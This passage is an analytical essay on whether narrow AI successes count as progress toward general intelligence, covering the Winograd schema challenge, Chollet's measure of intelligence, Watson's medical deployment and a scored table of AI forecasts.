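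Dreyfus also made a stronger claim, that there is no reason to think we are making progress towards AI or that AI is even possible. He wrote that if AI is impossible, it makes no sense to claim incremental progress towards it. That is true, but having no reason to think AI is possible only supports suspending judgement about narrow successes. Supporting the premise that they bring general intelligence no nearer would take a reason to think AI is impossible.

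Mitchell (2021) restated Bar-Hillel's idea in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. The first of the four fallacies she described is the assumption that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples of supposed first steps toward general intelligence were Deep Blue, Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Like Dreyfus, she thought the unexpected obstacle had always been common sense, the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing.

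She also explained why observers overestimate how general a success is. Researchers name their tests after the skills they hope to measure, such as "reading comprehension", so a high score leads to headlines that computers read better than people. But a system may have learned a shortcut, a statistical pattern in the training data that produces correct answers for the wrong reasons. It will then fail on texts where the pattern does not hold.

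This is a good reason to check what a test measured, but it does not prove that no continuum exists. Mitchell did not claim it did, and she listed how to assess progress toward general AI as an open question. Her three examples also differ in the way the monkey and the rocket do. Deep Blue's method led to little beyond chess, while GPT-3's successors use much the same method as GPT-3 and can do far more.

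The computer scientist Erik Larson claimed in his 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* that success on narrow applications gets us "not one step closer to general intelligence", as quoted by the website Conversational Leadership. He also wrote that the path to human-level AI "exists only in our imaginations", according to Mind Matters' *Harvard U Press Computer Science Author Gives AI a Reality Check* (2021).

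Larson at least gives a reason why the methods cannot be extended. He distinguishes calculation, which connects known facts, from analysis, which guesses at an explanation for them. Solving a murder or discovering a vaccine requires such guesses, and in his view nobody knows how to program or train a machine to make them. If he is right, better calculation will not lead to general intelligence. But he needs evidence that current methods cannot produce such guesses. The lack of a known procedure is not enough, because AlphaGo learned to judge Go positions even though nobody had written down how to do it.

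### Skill bought with engineering or data

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) gave a different argument for discounting narrow successes, which does not depend on whether narrow AI can lead to general AI. He argued that skill alone is very little evidence of intelligence, because builders can "buy" skill in two ways.

A program can succeed at a task because someone put the answers in by hand. An engineer can write a chatbot with a prepared reply to every expected question, and nobody thinks the chatbot is intelligent. Chollet compared such a program to the ink and paper of a written proof, since the intelligence belonged to the person who worked out what to write. Lighthill had said much the same about chess programs.

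The other way is to supply enough data. Suppose a program stores millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and makes the same move. With unlimited examples, the program could master any video game. Yet it would be no better at generalising than when it had stored only a hundred situations, and it would have no information about a second game.

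Chollet used this argument to answer people who complain of an AI effect. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and the ability they used would have let them learn many other things. A machine may have reached the same level without that ability. He concluded that skill at a single task does not demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range. This justifies the higher standard, but it does not show that the people who applied it after Deep Blue's victory had held it before. Chollet himself says that in the 1970s many researchers thought chess required the whole range of rational thought.

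His example of skill gained through extensive training was OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could play only a restricted version, with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, non-champion players within days found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet left open the possibility that a success could be evidence, and allowed that methods derived from deep learning might turn out to generalise more strongly. To find out, testers would have to account for prior knowledge and practice, as his definition of intelligence does, and for how far the test differed from the practice. A critic who follows him therefore has to ask how much engineering and data a success required before discounting it.

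Some skills also require too much data to be learned from examples alone. Chollet cites a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough for a deep learning model to learn to drive. Success at a task that examples cannot cover so densely is some evidence that a system can generalise. For instance, a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis could not have copied the proof from a stored example. Marcus could still reply that mathematics offers another shortcut, because a machine can try a huge number of steps and have each one checked.

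Chollet's own test could have a similar weakness. He designed ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, to be easy for people but hard to solve by memorising or brute force. But Aguilera Briones warns that a definition based so closely on one class of puzzle risks measuring aptitude at those puzzles rather than general intelligence.

### Shared methods, transfer and gradual broadening

A narrow program can bring general intelligence nearer if other researchers reuse its method. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) wrote that AlphaGo's combination of self-play and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) had greatly influenced the field, and cited the progress it made possible in Diplomacy, a game in which players negotiate alliances. Diplomacy is also a board game, however, and Chollet had written three years earlier that he knew of no use for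 AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games.

The transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, is a better example. In 2017, an observer who accepted the second premise would have ignored the transformer as merely a better way to translate. Many narrow methods never lead to more general ones, so the premise may be true of most narrow systems, but it is not true of all of them.

A system could also make progress through transfer, by using what it learned on one task to learn another. Mitchell points out that we expect people to be able to use what they learn in other contexts, whereas in 2021 a whole subfield of machine learning was still working on how to get machines to do this. Researchers can measure transfer for any pair of tasks. They could train one copy of a system on T and then on a second task, train another copy on the second task alone, and compare how much practice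 each needs on the second task. If the first copy needs much less, learning T has made the system a little more general.

In 2005, Kurzweil predicted that narrow AI would "continue to become less narrow" as researchers refined their methods and combined several of them in one system (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). Suppose a system that plays chess learns to translate, then to drive, and so on until it can do everything people can. At least one of those added abilities must have brought it closer to general intelligence, because otherwise it would have become general without ever getting closer.

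Like supporters of the core AGI hypothesis, a critic can doubt that engineers could ever join such abilities into one general system, and so avoid this conclusion. But that objection is to how the abilities are combined, so it would not apply to a single system that kept gaining new ones.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea, assumed in Kurzweil's prediction, that a line runs from narrow to general intelligence. They argue that there are so many possible goals and environments that any single scale of general intelligence would be arbitrary. If so, calling a system "nearer" or "no nearer" to general intelligence means little until someone says which tasks matter. Like the discounters, they think it unsafe to infer broad ability from excellent performance at one type of task. But they add that even very capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious to us, and that such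 failures alone do not show a lack of general intelligence.

A narrow success can even slow progress if it draws effort away from other work. *On the universal definition of intelligence* reports that some scholars suspect benchmarks have narrowed AI research to getting good at specific benchmarks.

### AI-complete tasks and the Winograd schemas

Solving a task can't be discounted as a narrow success if only a general system could solve it. Researchers call a task AI-complete if they believe it is of this kind. The name recalls the NP-complete problems of computer science, for which mathematicians have proved that a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all. There is no such proof for AI-complete tasks. Researchers use the label because they cannot see how a system without general intelligence could do the task.

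Pennachin and Goertzel considered the Turing test, in which a program has to imitate a person in a typed conversation, a sufficient but not necessary criterion for general intelligence. Chess once had a similar reputation. In 1973 Newell wrote that it involved planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Chollet comments that people do use these abilities to play chess, but that a machine can play it without any of them.

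In 2010 Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed a test that he hoped would be harder to cheat than Turing's. He based it on an example from Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators. Levesque called a pair of sentences like this a Winograd schema. Testers pick one sentence from each pair at random and ask what the pronoun refers to.

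The pairs were meant to block shortcuts. A program that always chooses the noun nearest the pronoun, for example, gets only one sentence of each pair right, so it averages 50 percent. People score around 95 percent. The rules also excluded sentences that a program could solve from the words alone. In one rejected example, women stop taking pills because they are "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", and pills cannot be pregnant. In another, a racing car passes a school bus because it is going so "fast" or so "slow", and "fast" often appears near "racing car" in ordinary text.

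With the shortcuts blocked, common sense seemed to be the only way left to answer the questions. To work out what "it" refers to in "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it's too large," a reader has to know that a thing must be smaller than its container. Other schemas concerned gratitude, stacked sacks or a parent's embarrassment at a party. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern presented the test as an alternative to Turing's. They expected that a system that could reason with all this knowledge would also know a good deal more and be able to acquire the rest.

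Several people warned the test's designers that this might not happen. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter predicted in an email to Davis that "very smart engineering types" would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence and leave the problem of understanding unsolved. Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the test. At a conference in 2012, Craig Boutilier asked whether the designers would be convinced that a system was intelligent if it passed.

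At first the test looked as hard as its designers had hoped. The only competition, held in 2016, used 60 similar pronoun problems, and the best of the six systems scored 58 percent. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to do better than chance on the original collection scored 57.1 percent in 2018. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan, a graduate student, and colleagues reached 72.5 percent on 273 of the sentences. That November another team reached 90.1 percent.

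Researchers trained these last two systems, both language models, on large amounts of ordinary text and then fine-tuned them on sentences like those in the test. The test's designers had never wanted anyone to train a program on Winograd schemas, because they meant to test programs that had already learned to interpret pronouns. But other researchers collected tens of thousands of similar sentences, many of which broke Levesque's rules.

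Some of the original sentences were also flawed. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A program could pick the roof simply because people often speak of repairing roofs and hardly ever of repairing trees. A 2018 analysis found 37 such sentences among the 273. A program that got all of these right and guessed the rest would score about 57 percent, enough to match the 2018 result but far below the November 2019 result. Later researchers suspected subtler clues and overlap with the training text, and found that scores dropped significantly when they corrected for such problems, though they studied only fine-tuned models.

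Kocijan and colleagues, who include Gary Marcus and two of the three people who wrote the original paper, concluded that Hofstadter and the others had been right. They now thought that two assumptions behind the test were false: that a system that solved it would have common sense, and that such a system could also act intelligently. They had assumed that because people use common sense to interpret these pronouns, a machine must use it too.

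Their conclusion also depends on the premise that the successful systems lacked common sense. Without it, the 90 percent score could just as well have shown that the systems had acquired some. As evidence, Kocijan and colleagues point out that language models often gave nonsensical answers and that robots understood little of their surroundings. This was reasonable evidence about the systems of 2022, but the conclusion would need new support as models stopped making such mistakes.

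Larson had used the same kind of sentence to show the limits of AI. In a talk that Mind Matters reported in November 2021, he focused on ambiguous pronouns and said that computers cannot make the inferences needed to interpret them. By then, systems had been scoring 90 percent on Winograd schemas for two years. He could have replied, like Hofstadter, that the systems did this without understanding, but then he could no longer have used failure with pronouns as evidence that computers do not understand.

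### When discounting is rational

Changing one's view of a test after a machine passes it can be fair or evasive, and a small calculation helps show the difference. Let G be the claim that a certain set of methods will extend to most tasks. Suppose an observer gives G a probability of 0.10, and researchers then try to use these methods to solve task T. They might find a solution that also works for many other tasks, a solution specific to T, or no solution. The observer estimates beforehand how likely each result is if G is true and if G is false. From these estimates and the starting probability, we can calculate what probability the observer should give G after each result.

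| Result | Chance if G is true | Chance if G is false | Belief in G afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-method solution | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Task-specific solution | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.055 |
| No solution | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.018 |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. For a task-specific solution, the probability that G is true and this result occurs is 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.02. The probability that G is false and this result occurs is 0.90 × 0.38, or 0.342. The belief in G afterwards is therefore 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.342), or about 0.055.

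This observer is right to discount a task-specific success. Such a success even lowers their belief in G, because general methods would probably have produced a general solution. But failing to solve T would lower it more, so the observer cannot treat the two outcomes as equally strong evidence against G.

Kurzweil would dispute the estimates. If he thinks that general methods usually produce specialised systems first, he might put the chances at 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 if G is true. If he kept the earlier estimates for the case where G is false, a task-specific success would raise his belief in G from 0.10 to about 0.15. He and the first observer could both be reasonable and agree about everything the machine did, but still disagree about what the early stages of a general technology look like. They could look for evidence about that in the history of other technologies.

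Someone who waits for the result and then calls every success task-specific will believe G less whatever happens. Their belief falls from 0.10 to 0.055 if researchers solve T, and to 0.018 if they fail. But if we know in advance that we will believe something less, we should believe it less already. Our present belief has to equal the average of the beliefs we might end up with, weighted by their probabilities. The table meets this condition, because the three results have probabilities of 0.088, 0.362 and 0.55, and the weighted average of the last column is 0.10.

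The person has misused the second row, which applies only to successes that really are task-specific. If they call every success task-specific, they will use the label with probability 0.90 if G is true (0.70 + 0.20) and 0.40 if it is false (0.02 + 0.38). Hearing them say "only task-specific" should therefore double our belief in G to 0.20. An honest observer who cannot tell the two kinds of solution apart should update by the same amount after a success.

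Such mistakes also add up. Suppose the methods produce general solutions to three separate tasks, and the person calls each solution task-specific. If the person treats the three results as independent, their belief in G falls to about 0.016, slightly lower than after a single failure, even though each success was strong evidence for G.

An observer using the table also has to define a general-method solution before seeing the result, because the definition can determine whether belief in G rises or falls. In the Winograd case, if the same trained system must do other kinds of task without retraining, the fine-tuned models of 2019 were task-specific, and belief in G should fall to 0.055. If the same procedure only has to work for other tasks after researchers retrain the model, the solution was general, and belief should rise to 0.80. An observer who chose the definition after seeing the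 result could justify either figure.

Hofstadter predicted eight years in advance that engineers would pass the test without solving the problem of understanding, so he can't have invented the objection to explain away their success. Kocijan and colleagues changed their minds after the test was passed, but they admitted it and suggested harder tests, such as free-form questions about a long document or a new task that the system has to carry out from spoken or written instructions. They were less careful when they wrote that the abilities of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, "even if consistent", would not prove that artificially intelligent agents exist, because they did not say which abilities would.

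### Monster-barring

The philosopher Imre Lakatos described a similar evasion in mathematics and called it "monster-barring". In his book *Proofs and Refutations*, an imaginary class discusses a theorem that the number of corners minus edges plus faces is always 2 for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

One pupil then proposes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. This has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another pupil calls it a monster, not a polyhedron, and offers a new definition that excludes it. Whenever someone finds another counterexample, he tightens the definition again. The theorem survives only because "polyhedron" gradually comes to mean a solid that obeys it.

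Lakatos preferred to look for the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks. In the class's proof, the teacher removes one face and stretches the rest of the surface flat, which is impossible with the hollow cube. The mathematician can then state explicitly that the theorem applies only to solids whose surface can be stretched flat this way. The theorem now covers fewer solids, but anyone can check whether a new solid meets the condition before counting its corners.

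Kocijan and colleagues did something similar with the Winograd schemas. They identified the assumption that had failed, which was that machines must interpret pronouns the way people do. A monster-barrer would have said only that the machines weren't really interpreting pronouns, and would have made the same objection about the next test.

Language models turned out to be much broader than the systems Larson had called narrow. Larson (2025) responded by adopting a third label, "Wide AI", for systems that can converse about many subjects. This was more candid than insisting that they were narrow, but in Mind Matters' *Wide AI, While Still Just Automation, Is a Genuine Advance* (2025) he still denied that their breadth was a step toward general intelligence.

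One of his reasons comes close to monster-barring. He argues that to automate any problem, engineers must represent it in a form a computer can handle and specify a finite series of steps for solving it. If they can do this, he writes, "you've already narrowed it". By this rule, even a program that did everything people can do would be narrow, because it was a program. In 2021 he had said that a fundamental innovation might make general intelligence on a computer possible, but it is hard to see what innovation could do so under this rule, since every program represents its problem and follows specified steps.

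His other reason is that if Wide AI were a real way out of narrowness, we would see continuing progress from language models toward AGI. He took OpenAI's GPT-5 as a sign that this progress had stalled. Later models can show whether he was right about that, provided he does not fall back on the rule if they improve.

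## What the labels predicted and what happened

Larson's remark about GPT-5 was a forecast, and many other uses of the labels imply forecasts that speakers seldom spell out. Calling a system narrow implies that it will fail outside its area. When people say that researchers have built only narrow AI, they often also imply that researchers won't build anything broader for a long time. The first forecast can be right even if the second is wrong, because Deep Blue could remain a chess machine while researchers elsewhere found a much broader method.

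To score a forecast, we need to know what someone said, what it implied about later events and what happened. Some forecasts are too vague for this. Around the time of Watson's quiz victory, the journalist Stephen Baker told Scientific American that AI would fall short of the complexity of human communication for "a long while". Chatbots that could converse about almost anything arrived within twelve years, and Baker's supporters and critics could both say this proved them right.

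### Deep Blue and Watson

Calling Deep Blue narrow in 1997 implied that its skill at chess would not carry over to other work, and it did not. IBM's researchers built a different system to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. According to the research firm Advisory Board (2021), which drew on a New York Times report, the IBM scientist David Ferrucci first proposed a machine for question-and-answer games in 2006, as a way to advance natural language processing. His team's software, DeepQA, generated many possible answers to a clue, gathered evidence about each and calculated how much confidence it deserved. The label "narrow" predicted correctly here, but the prediction was a safe one because Deep Blue could take only chess positions as input.

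Watson is a better test because informed people disagreed about it at the time. Communications of the ACM reported that the industry analyst Richard Doherty called it the most significant breakthrough of the century, while its makers were far more modest. In a promotional video from January 2011, a month before the match, Ferrucci said that winning at *Jeopardy!* would not mean that anyone had "completely conquered the language understanding task". A reader quoted this in a comment on Language Log's *Could Watson parse a snowclone*, and the post's author replied that IBM had titled another video "Computer Understands Natural Language". Advisory Board reports that Ferrucci also warned people within IBM that Watson was not an all-purpose answer machine.

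According to Current Analysis' *IBM Sells Watson Health* (2022), IBM believed it could develop DeepQA to help doctors diagnose cancer and choose the best therapy for each patient. One of its first partners was the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. At a news conference in October 2013, the two announced the Oncology Expert Advisor, which would interpret patients' records and the medical literature. They were trying it first on leukaemia. The Texas Tribune (2013) described the work as part of a campaign to dramatically reduce deaths from eight types of cancer.

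MD Anderson's project with IBM was meant to help cancer doctors elsewhere give the same quality of care as the hospital's own doctors, but the trade magazine CIO reported that this never happened. The hospital signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012 and extended it 12 times. It spent $62 million, of which almost $40 million went to IBM and over $21 million to the consultancy PwC. By September 2016 no doctor was using the system to treat patients, nobody had tried it outside MD Anderson, and IBM had ended its support. IBM and the university agreed that the system was not ready for clinical use, although IBM maintained that the first pilot had succeeded. IBM sold its Watson Health business in 2022.

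The audit that revealed the costs of MD Anderson's Watson project examined only contracts and purchasing, and the auditors warned readers not to take it as a verdict on the technology, though people often cite the project as proof that Watson was narrow. Dworetzky (2017) reported in *MD Anderson puts IBM Watson project on hold* that the business arrangement was to blame. A far more capable system might also have failed under the same management. The hospital changed its electronic records system in 2016, and nobody updated the Advisor to read the new records. The project had also grown from one kind of leukaemia to six, and then to lung cancer.

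The researchers found that Watson could not draw insights from new medical articles by itself, or mine patients' records as they had expected, according to the laboratory news site Dark Daily. IBM sold a separate product, Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments using published guidelines and the expertise of another hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. A sales representative said it could identify new approaches to cancer care, but Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* recounts that reporters for the health news site STAT found it created no new knowledge. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, covers 26 studies of Watson for Oncology in five countries. The product's recommendations matched those of teams of cancer specialists in 23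 to 96 percent of cases. Agreement tended to be lower where patients had limited access to the treatments it recommended, so disagreement does not always mean that the product was wrong.

"Narrow" therefore predicted Watson's difficulties fairly well, even though Watson could answer questions on topics as varied as opera, rivers and *The Simpsons*. It was narrow in that it handled one kind of question, a short clue with one known answer, and each new use required more work from people. According to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*, engineers had to adapt it for medicine and then for each discipline and task. Eric Brown, who directed Watson research, described it as a collection of technologies that IBM combined differently for every customer. So the Watson in Houston was not quite the machine that had won the quiz, and IBM's use of one name for both made the skill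 look easier to transfer than it was.

### The "broad chasm" of 2016

The US National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016, seven months after AlphaGo beat Lee Se-dol. The report described remarkable progress in narrow AI, in areas such as strategic games, translation, self-driving cars and image recognition. But it said "a broad chasm" seemed to separate this from general AI, which the Council expected to be at least decades away. In a covering letter, two of President Obama's science advisers wrote that machines were very unlikely to match the breadth of human intelligence within 20 years, though they would overtake people at more and more tasks.

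The Council explained in a note that narrow AI was a set of separate problems, each of which seemed to need its own methods, so nobody could feasibly generalise one solution into broadly intelligent behaviour. In another note, it warned against inferring wide abilities from success at one task. Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, it recalled, but it took 40 years.

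The advisers were right that machines would overtake people at more and more tasks. Their 20-year forecast about general AI runs until 2036, so it is still open unless one accepts the claims that general AI has already arrived. The reason given in the note held for less than a year, because the transformer, introduced in 2017 for translation, one of the Council's narrow areas, later spread to many others. An official who relied in 2016 on the chasm between narrow and general AI would have planned for a separate system in each of these areas.

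The Council wrote cautiously that a chasm "seems" to exist between narrow and general AI, and it was right that attempts to expand narrow systems into general ones had made little headway by then. It also noted that the pace of recent progress had surprised experts. On a popular test of image recognition, the best system's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, below the human rate of 5 percent. The Council could have taken the experts' surprise as a reason to doubt their dates for general AI as well.

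### GPT-3, mathematics and proteins

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, critics pointed out that it only predicted the next piece of text. That August, Ernest Davis, who had helped design the Winograd test, and Gary Marcus published a selection of GPT-3's blunders in *MIT Technology Review*. In one, the prompt described a thirsty person who pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking it and dying.

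The critics were right about the system they were criticizing, which was not reliable enough to give advice about drinks. But many readers took "it only predicts text" as a forecast that models trained this way would never do much more than imitate, and that forecast was wrong. Text prediction is still the foundation of training, though no longer all of it, and it was the most productive method of the six years after people dismissed it in 2020.

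Hardly anyone foresaw AI's results in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was that it would take until about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each. AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that estimate. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems, and in November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

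OpenAI applied general-purpose models to protein design in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, released on 24 November 2026. Biologists usually design new proteins with specialised programs such as RFdiffusion, but the GPT-6 models did it by reasoning and writing ordinary code. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) gives the figures in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* ("OpenAI says GPT-6 can independently design protein structures; experimental success rate still lags behind specialised models").

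In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialised programs then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 percent) attached to their targets, including at least one for each target. In the second experiment, the researchers tested new sequences for existing antibodies and similar proteins. When they redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), 128 of 182 new sequences attached. Of 272 fragments based on five medical antibodies, 179 could still bind.

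Larson had argued that nobody knows how to make a machine guess at an explanation. In one case that 凤凰网科技 describes, the model proposed two ways a new protein might interact with an immune receptor, then wrote and ran code to explore which shapes and amino acids would support them. Larson could say that the model was recombining what it had read. But scientists also start from what they have read, so he would need to explain how the model's proposals differ from the guesses he thought machines could not make.

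Goldfeder and colleagues predicted that a broad system would be very unlikely to beat a specialized one at protein folding. Protein design is a fair place to look for the same pattern. RFdiffusion's developers reported a 19 percent success rate in their original paper, well above GPT-6.2's 10.9 percent, although the two figures come from separate experiments. GPT-6.2 also came slightly behind RFdiffusion on MotifBench, a computer-scored test in which a program must build a protein around a given structural feature. But OpenAI's newest internal model produced acceptable designs 43.7 percent of the time, against RFdiffusion's 27.8 percent, though laboratory tests have not yet confirmed that lead.

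Two days earlier, Marcus had named biology as a field where answers cannot be checked the way they can in mathematics. He was writing about methods that rely on formal proof, and GPT-6 used none of those methods here, so the protein results do not refute him. But they do count against anyone who had taken the mathematical results as evidence that these models were mathematical specialists.

### Forecasts that expected too much

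People who expected general AI soon have made bad forecasts too. In the preface to their 2007 book, Goertzel and Pennachin loosely defined AGI as AI systems with reasonable self-understanding and self-control that could solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. The most optimistic serious estimates they had heard put it 5 to 10 years away, or about 2012 to 2017. In 2017 the latest triumph was AlphaZero, which played only board games. The editors were only reporting these estimates, and they also reported others that ran to centuries, so hardly any outcome would have surprised the field as a whole.

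AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is an online tracker of what it calls the loudest predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five and counted four as misses. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and the claim by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The label "narrow" would have helped Hinton, because a program that reads scans as well as a radiologist does only one part of the job, and hospitals still need someone to do the rest. The one prediction that came true was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in 2025. Loud predictions are not a fair sample, since people repeat the boldest ones most.

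Company leaders' forecasts were more accurate than that record suggests. Todd found that most leaders were only slightly too optimistic in the 18 months before October 2026, and that what they promised in six months typically took six to 18 months. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus had made a correct forecast about formal verification in 2024, so he predicted where the progress would come better than how far it would go.

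The table scores the main forecasts. Where a speaker left the implication unstated, the second column gives a reconstruction, which the speaker might dispute.

| Forecast | What it implied | What happened by late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue is narrow (1997) | Its skill will not carry over | IBM wrote new software for its next contest | Right |
| Optimistic estimates in the AGI book (2007) | AGI by about 2017 | No such system by then | Wrong |
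| Ferrucci on Watson (2011) | A quiz victory is far from a mastery of language | Watson struggled with medical articles and records | Right |
| Hinton on radiologists (2016) | Obsolete by 2021 | Hospitals still needed them | Wrong |
| US Council on methods (2016) | Each application needs its own methods | One kind of network serves many applications | Wrong |
| US advisers on dates (2016) | No general AI before 2036 | People dispute whether it exists | Open |
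| GPT-3 only predicts text (2020) | Such models will not get much further | Its successors solve open problems | Wrong |
| Larson on guessing (2021) | No known way to train machines to guess at explanations | GPT-6 proposed and explored ways for proteins to interact | Probably wrong |
| Researchers' survey (2024) | A Millennium-type solution in about 2054 | AI solved one in 2026 | Wrong |
| Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) | Specialists will beat a broad system at proteins | Mixed results against RFdiffusion | Open |

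The labels "weak" and "narrow" tended to be accurate when people applied them to existing machines, but not when they used them to predict what researchers would build next. Ten well-known cases cannot show how often this happens, but it is to be expected, because an engineer can inspect Watson and see what it lacks, whereas nobody in 2016 could inspect the transformer, which was introduced in 2017.

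### Did the label cause the errors?

The label is easiest to blame for the Council's forecast, because the Council cited the split between narrow and general AI as a reason. But people also underestimated AI when the split could not have misled them. Go is a narrow task by any definition, yet before AlphaGo most AI experts believed that a victory over the best human players was another 15 to 20 years away, according to the American research organisation CNA. The fall in image recognition errors also surprised experts, though predicting it did not require them to think about general intelligence.

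Todd's review also suggests a wider cause. He compared forecasts with events over 18 months and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was.

Todd includes himself, though he had never treated general AI as remote. In March 2025 he argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030. That August he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He also predicted 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. He gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a problem like the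 Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027.

He gives several reasons for these mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster pace would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated early gains. If a score doubles at a steady rate, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20, but he had treated it more like 10 to 12. Neither mistake has to do with whether a system is narrow.

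Todd's remaining reason does resemble what the label "narrow" implies. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new insights. He didn't call anything narrow, but he still believed that success at one kind of task would not carry over to another.

A direct test would compare how well people who did and didn't rely on the distinction between narrow and general AI predicted the same events, but the published comparisons sort forecasters by background. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored a large tournament on threats to humanity and found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that nothing would change and one that current trends would continue. Extending a trend doesn't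 require distinguishing narrow from general AI. But the tournament covered much besides AI, and the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow changes.

Forecasters have also done well at times. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent. The result was 40.7 percent. The median was also about right for a test of AI research skills, but it was some 12 points too low for simple computer use and 20 points too low for hacking. These forecasts were for named tests about a year ahead. Older forecasts about single tasks were also mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored milestones from a survey of experts and found that AI became good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2019, the year they expected, and could explain its moves in a computer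 game in 2022, four years earlier than they expected.

The closest thing to evidence about people who reject the split is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI quickly goes from writing software to surpassing humans at almost everything. Events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario described, and Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts. Its accuracy seems to favour people who reject the split, but they usually expect rapid progress, so any period of rapid progress will make them look right. The optimists in the 2007 book also saw a path to AGI, and the next ten years went against them.

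Forecasters have also chosen to forecast different things. *Modeling AI* (2024) builds its indices on a division that begins with narrow and general AI. *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* instead uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that causes a transition at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could meet this definition while lacking many human abilities. We cannot rank these approaches by accuracy because they forecast different events.

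The simplest explanation for the errors is that forecasters expected the future to resemble the recent past. They underestimated how quickly AI would improve at Go, at image tasks and on benchmarks they had no reason to label narrow or general, so the labels were probably not the main cause. Dividing AI into narrow and general did make their expectation look like a finding about the nature of AI, which may have made it harder to revise.

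Although forecasters underestimated some things, most of them, Todd included, correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or national income by now. A critic could reasonably cite this in support of calling these systems weak or narrow. A model can score 94 percent on a mathematics test and still do only part of most people's jobs, much as the scan-reading programs did only part of a radiologist's.

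### "We only have narrow AI" as an argument about safety

People have also used the labels to decide which dangers deserve attention. The National Science and Technology Council judged that general AI was decades away and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that governments should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with present ones, such as threats to privacy and security, while funding research into later ones.

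This was not a dismissal, and some of the people most worried about advanced AI welcomed it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep such systems safe, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) and noted the Council's support for research on long-term risks. But the argument depends on the forecast more than the Council admitted, because the same policies suit both cases only if governments will have time to change course later. If general AI might arrive within ten years, and the rules and safety methods for it take ten years to develop, a government that waits may not have them ready in time.

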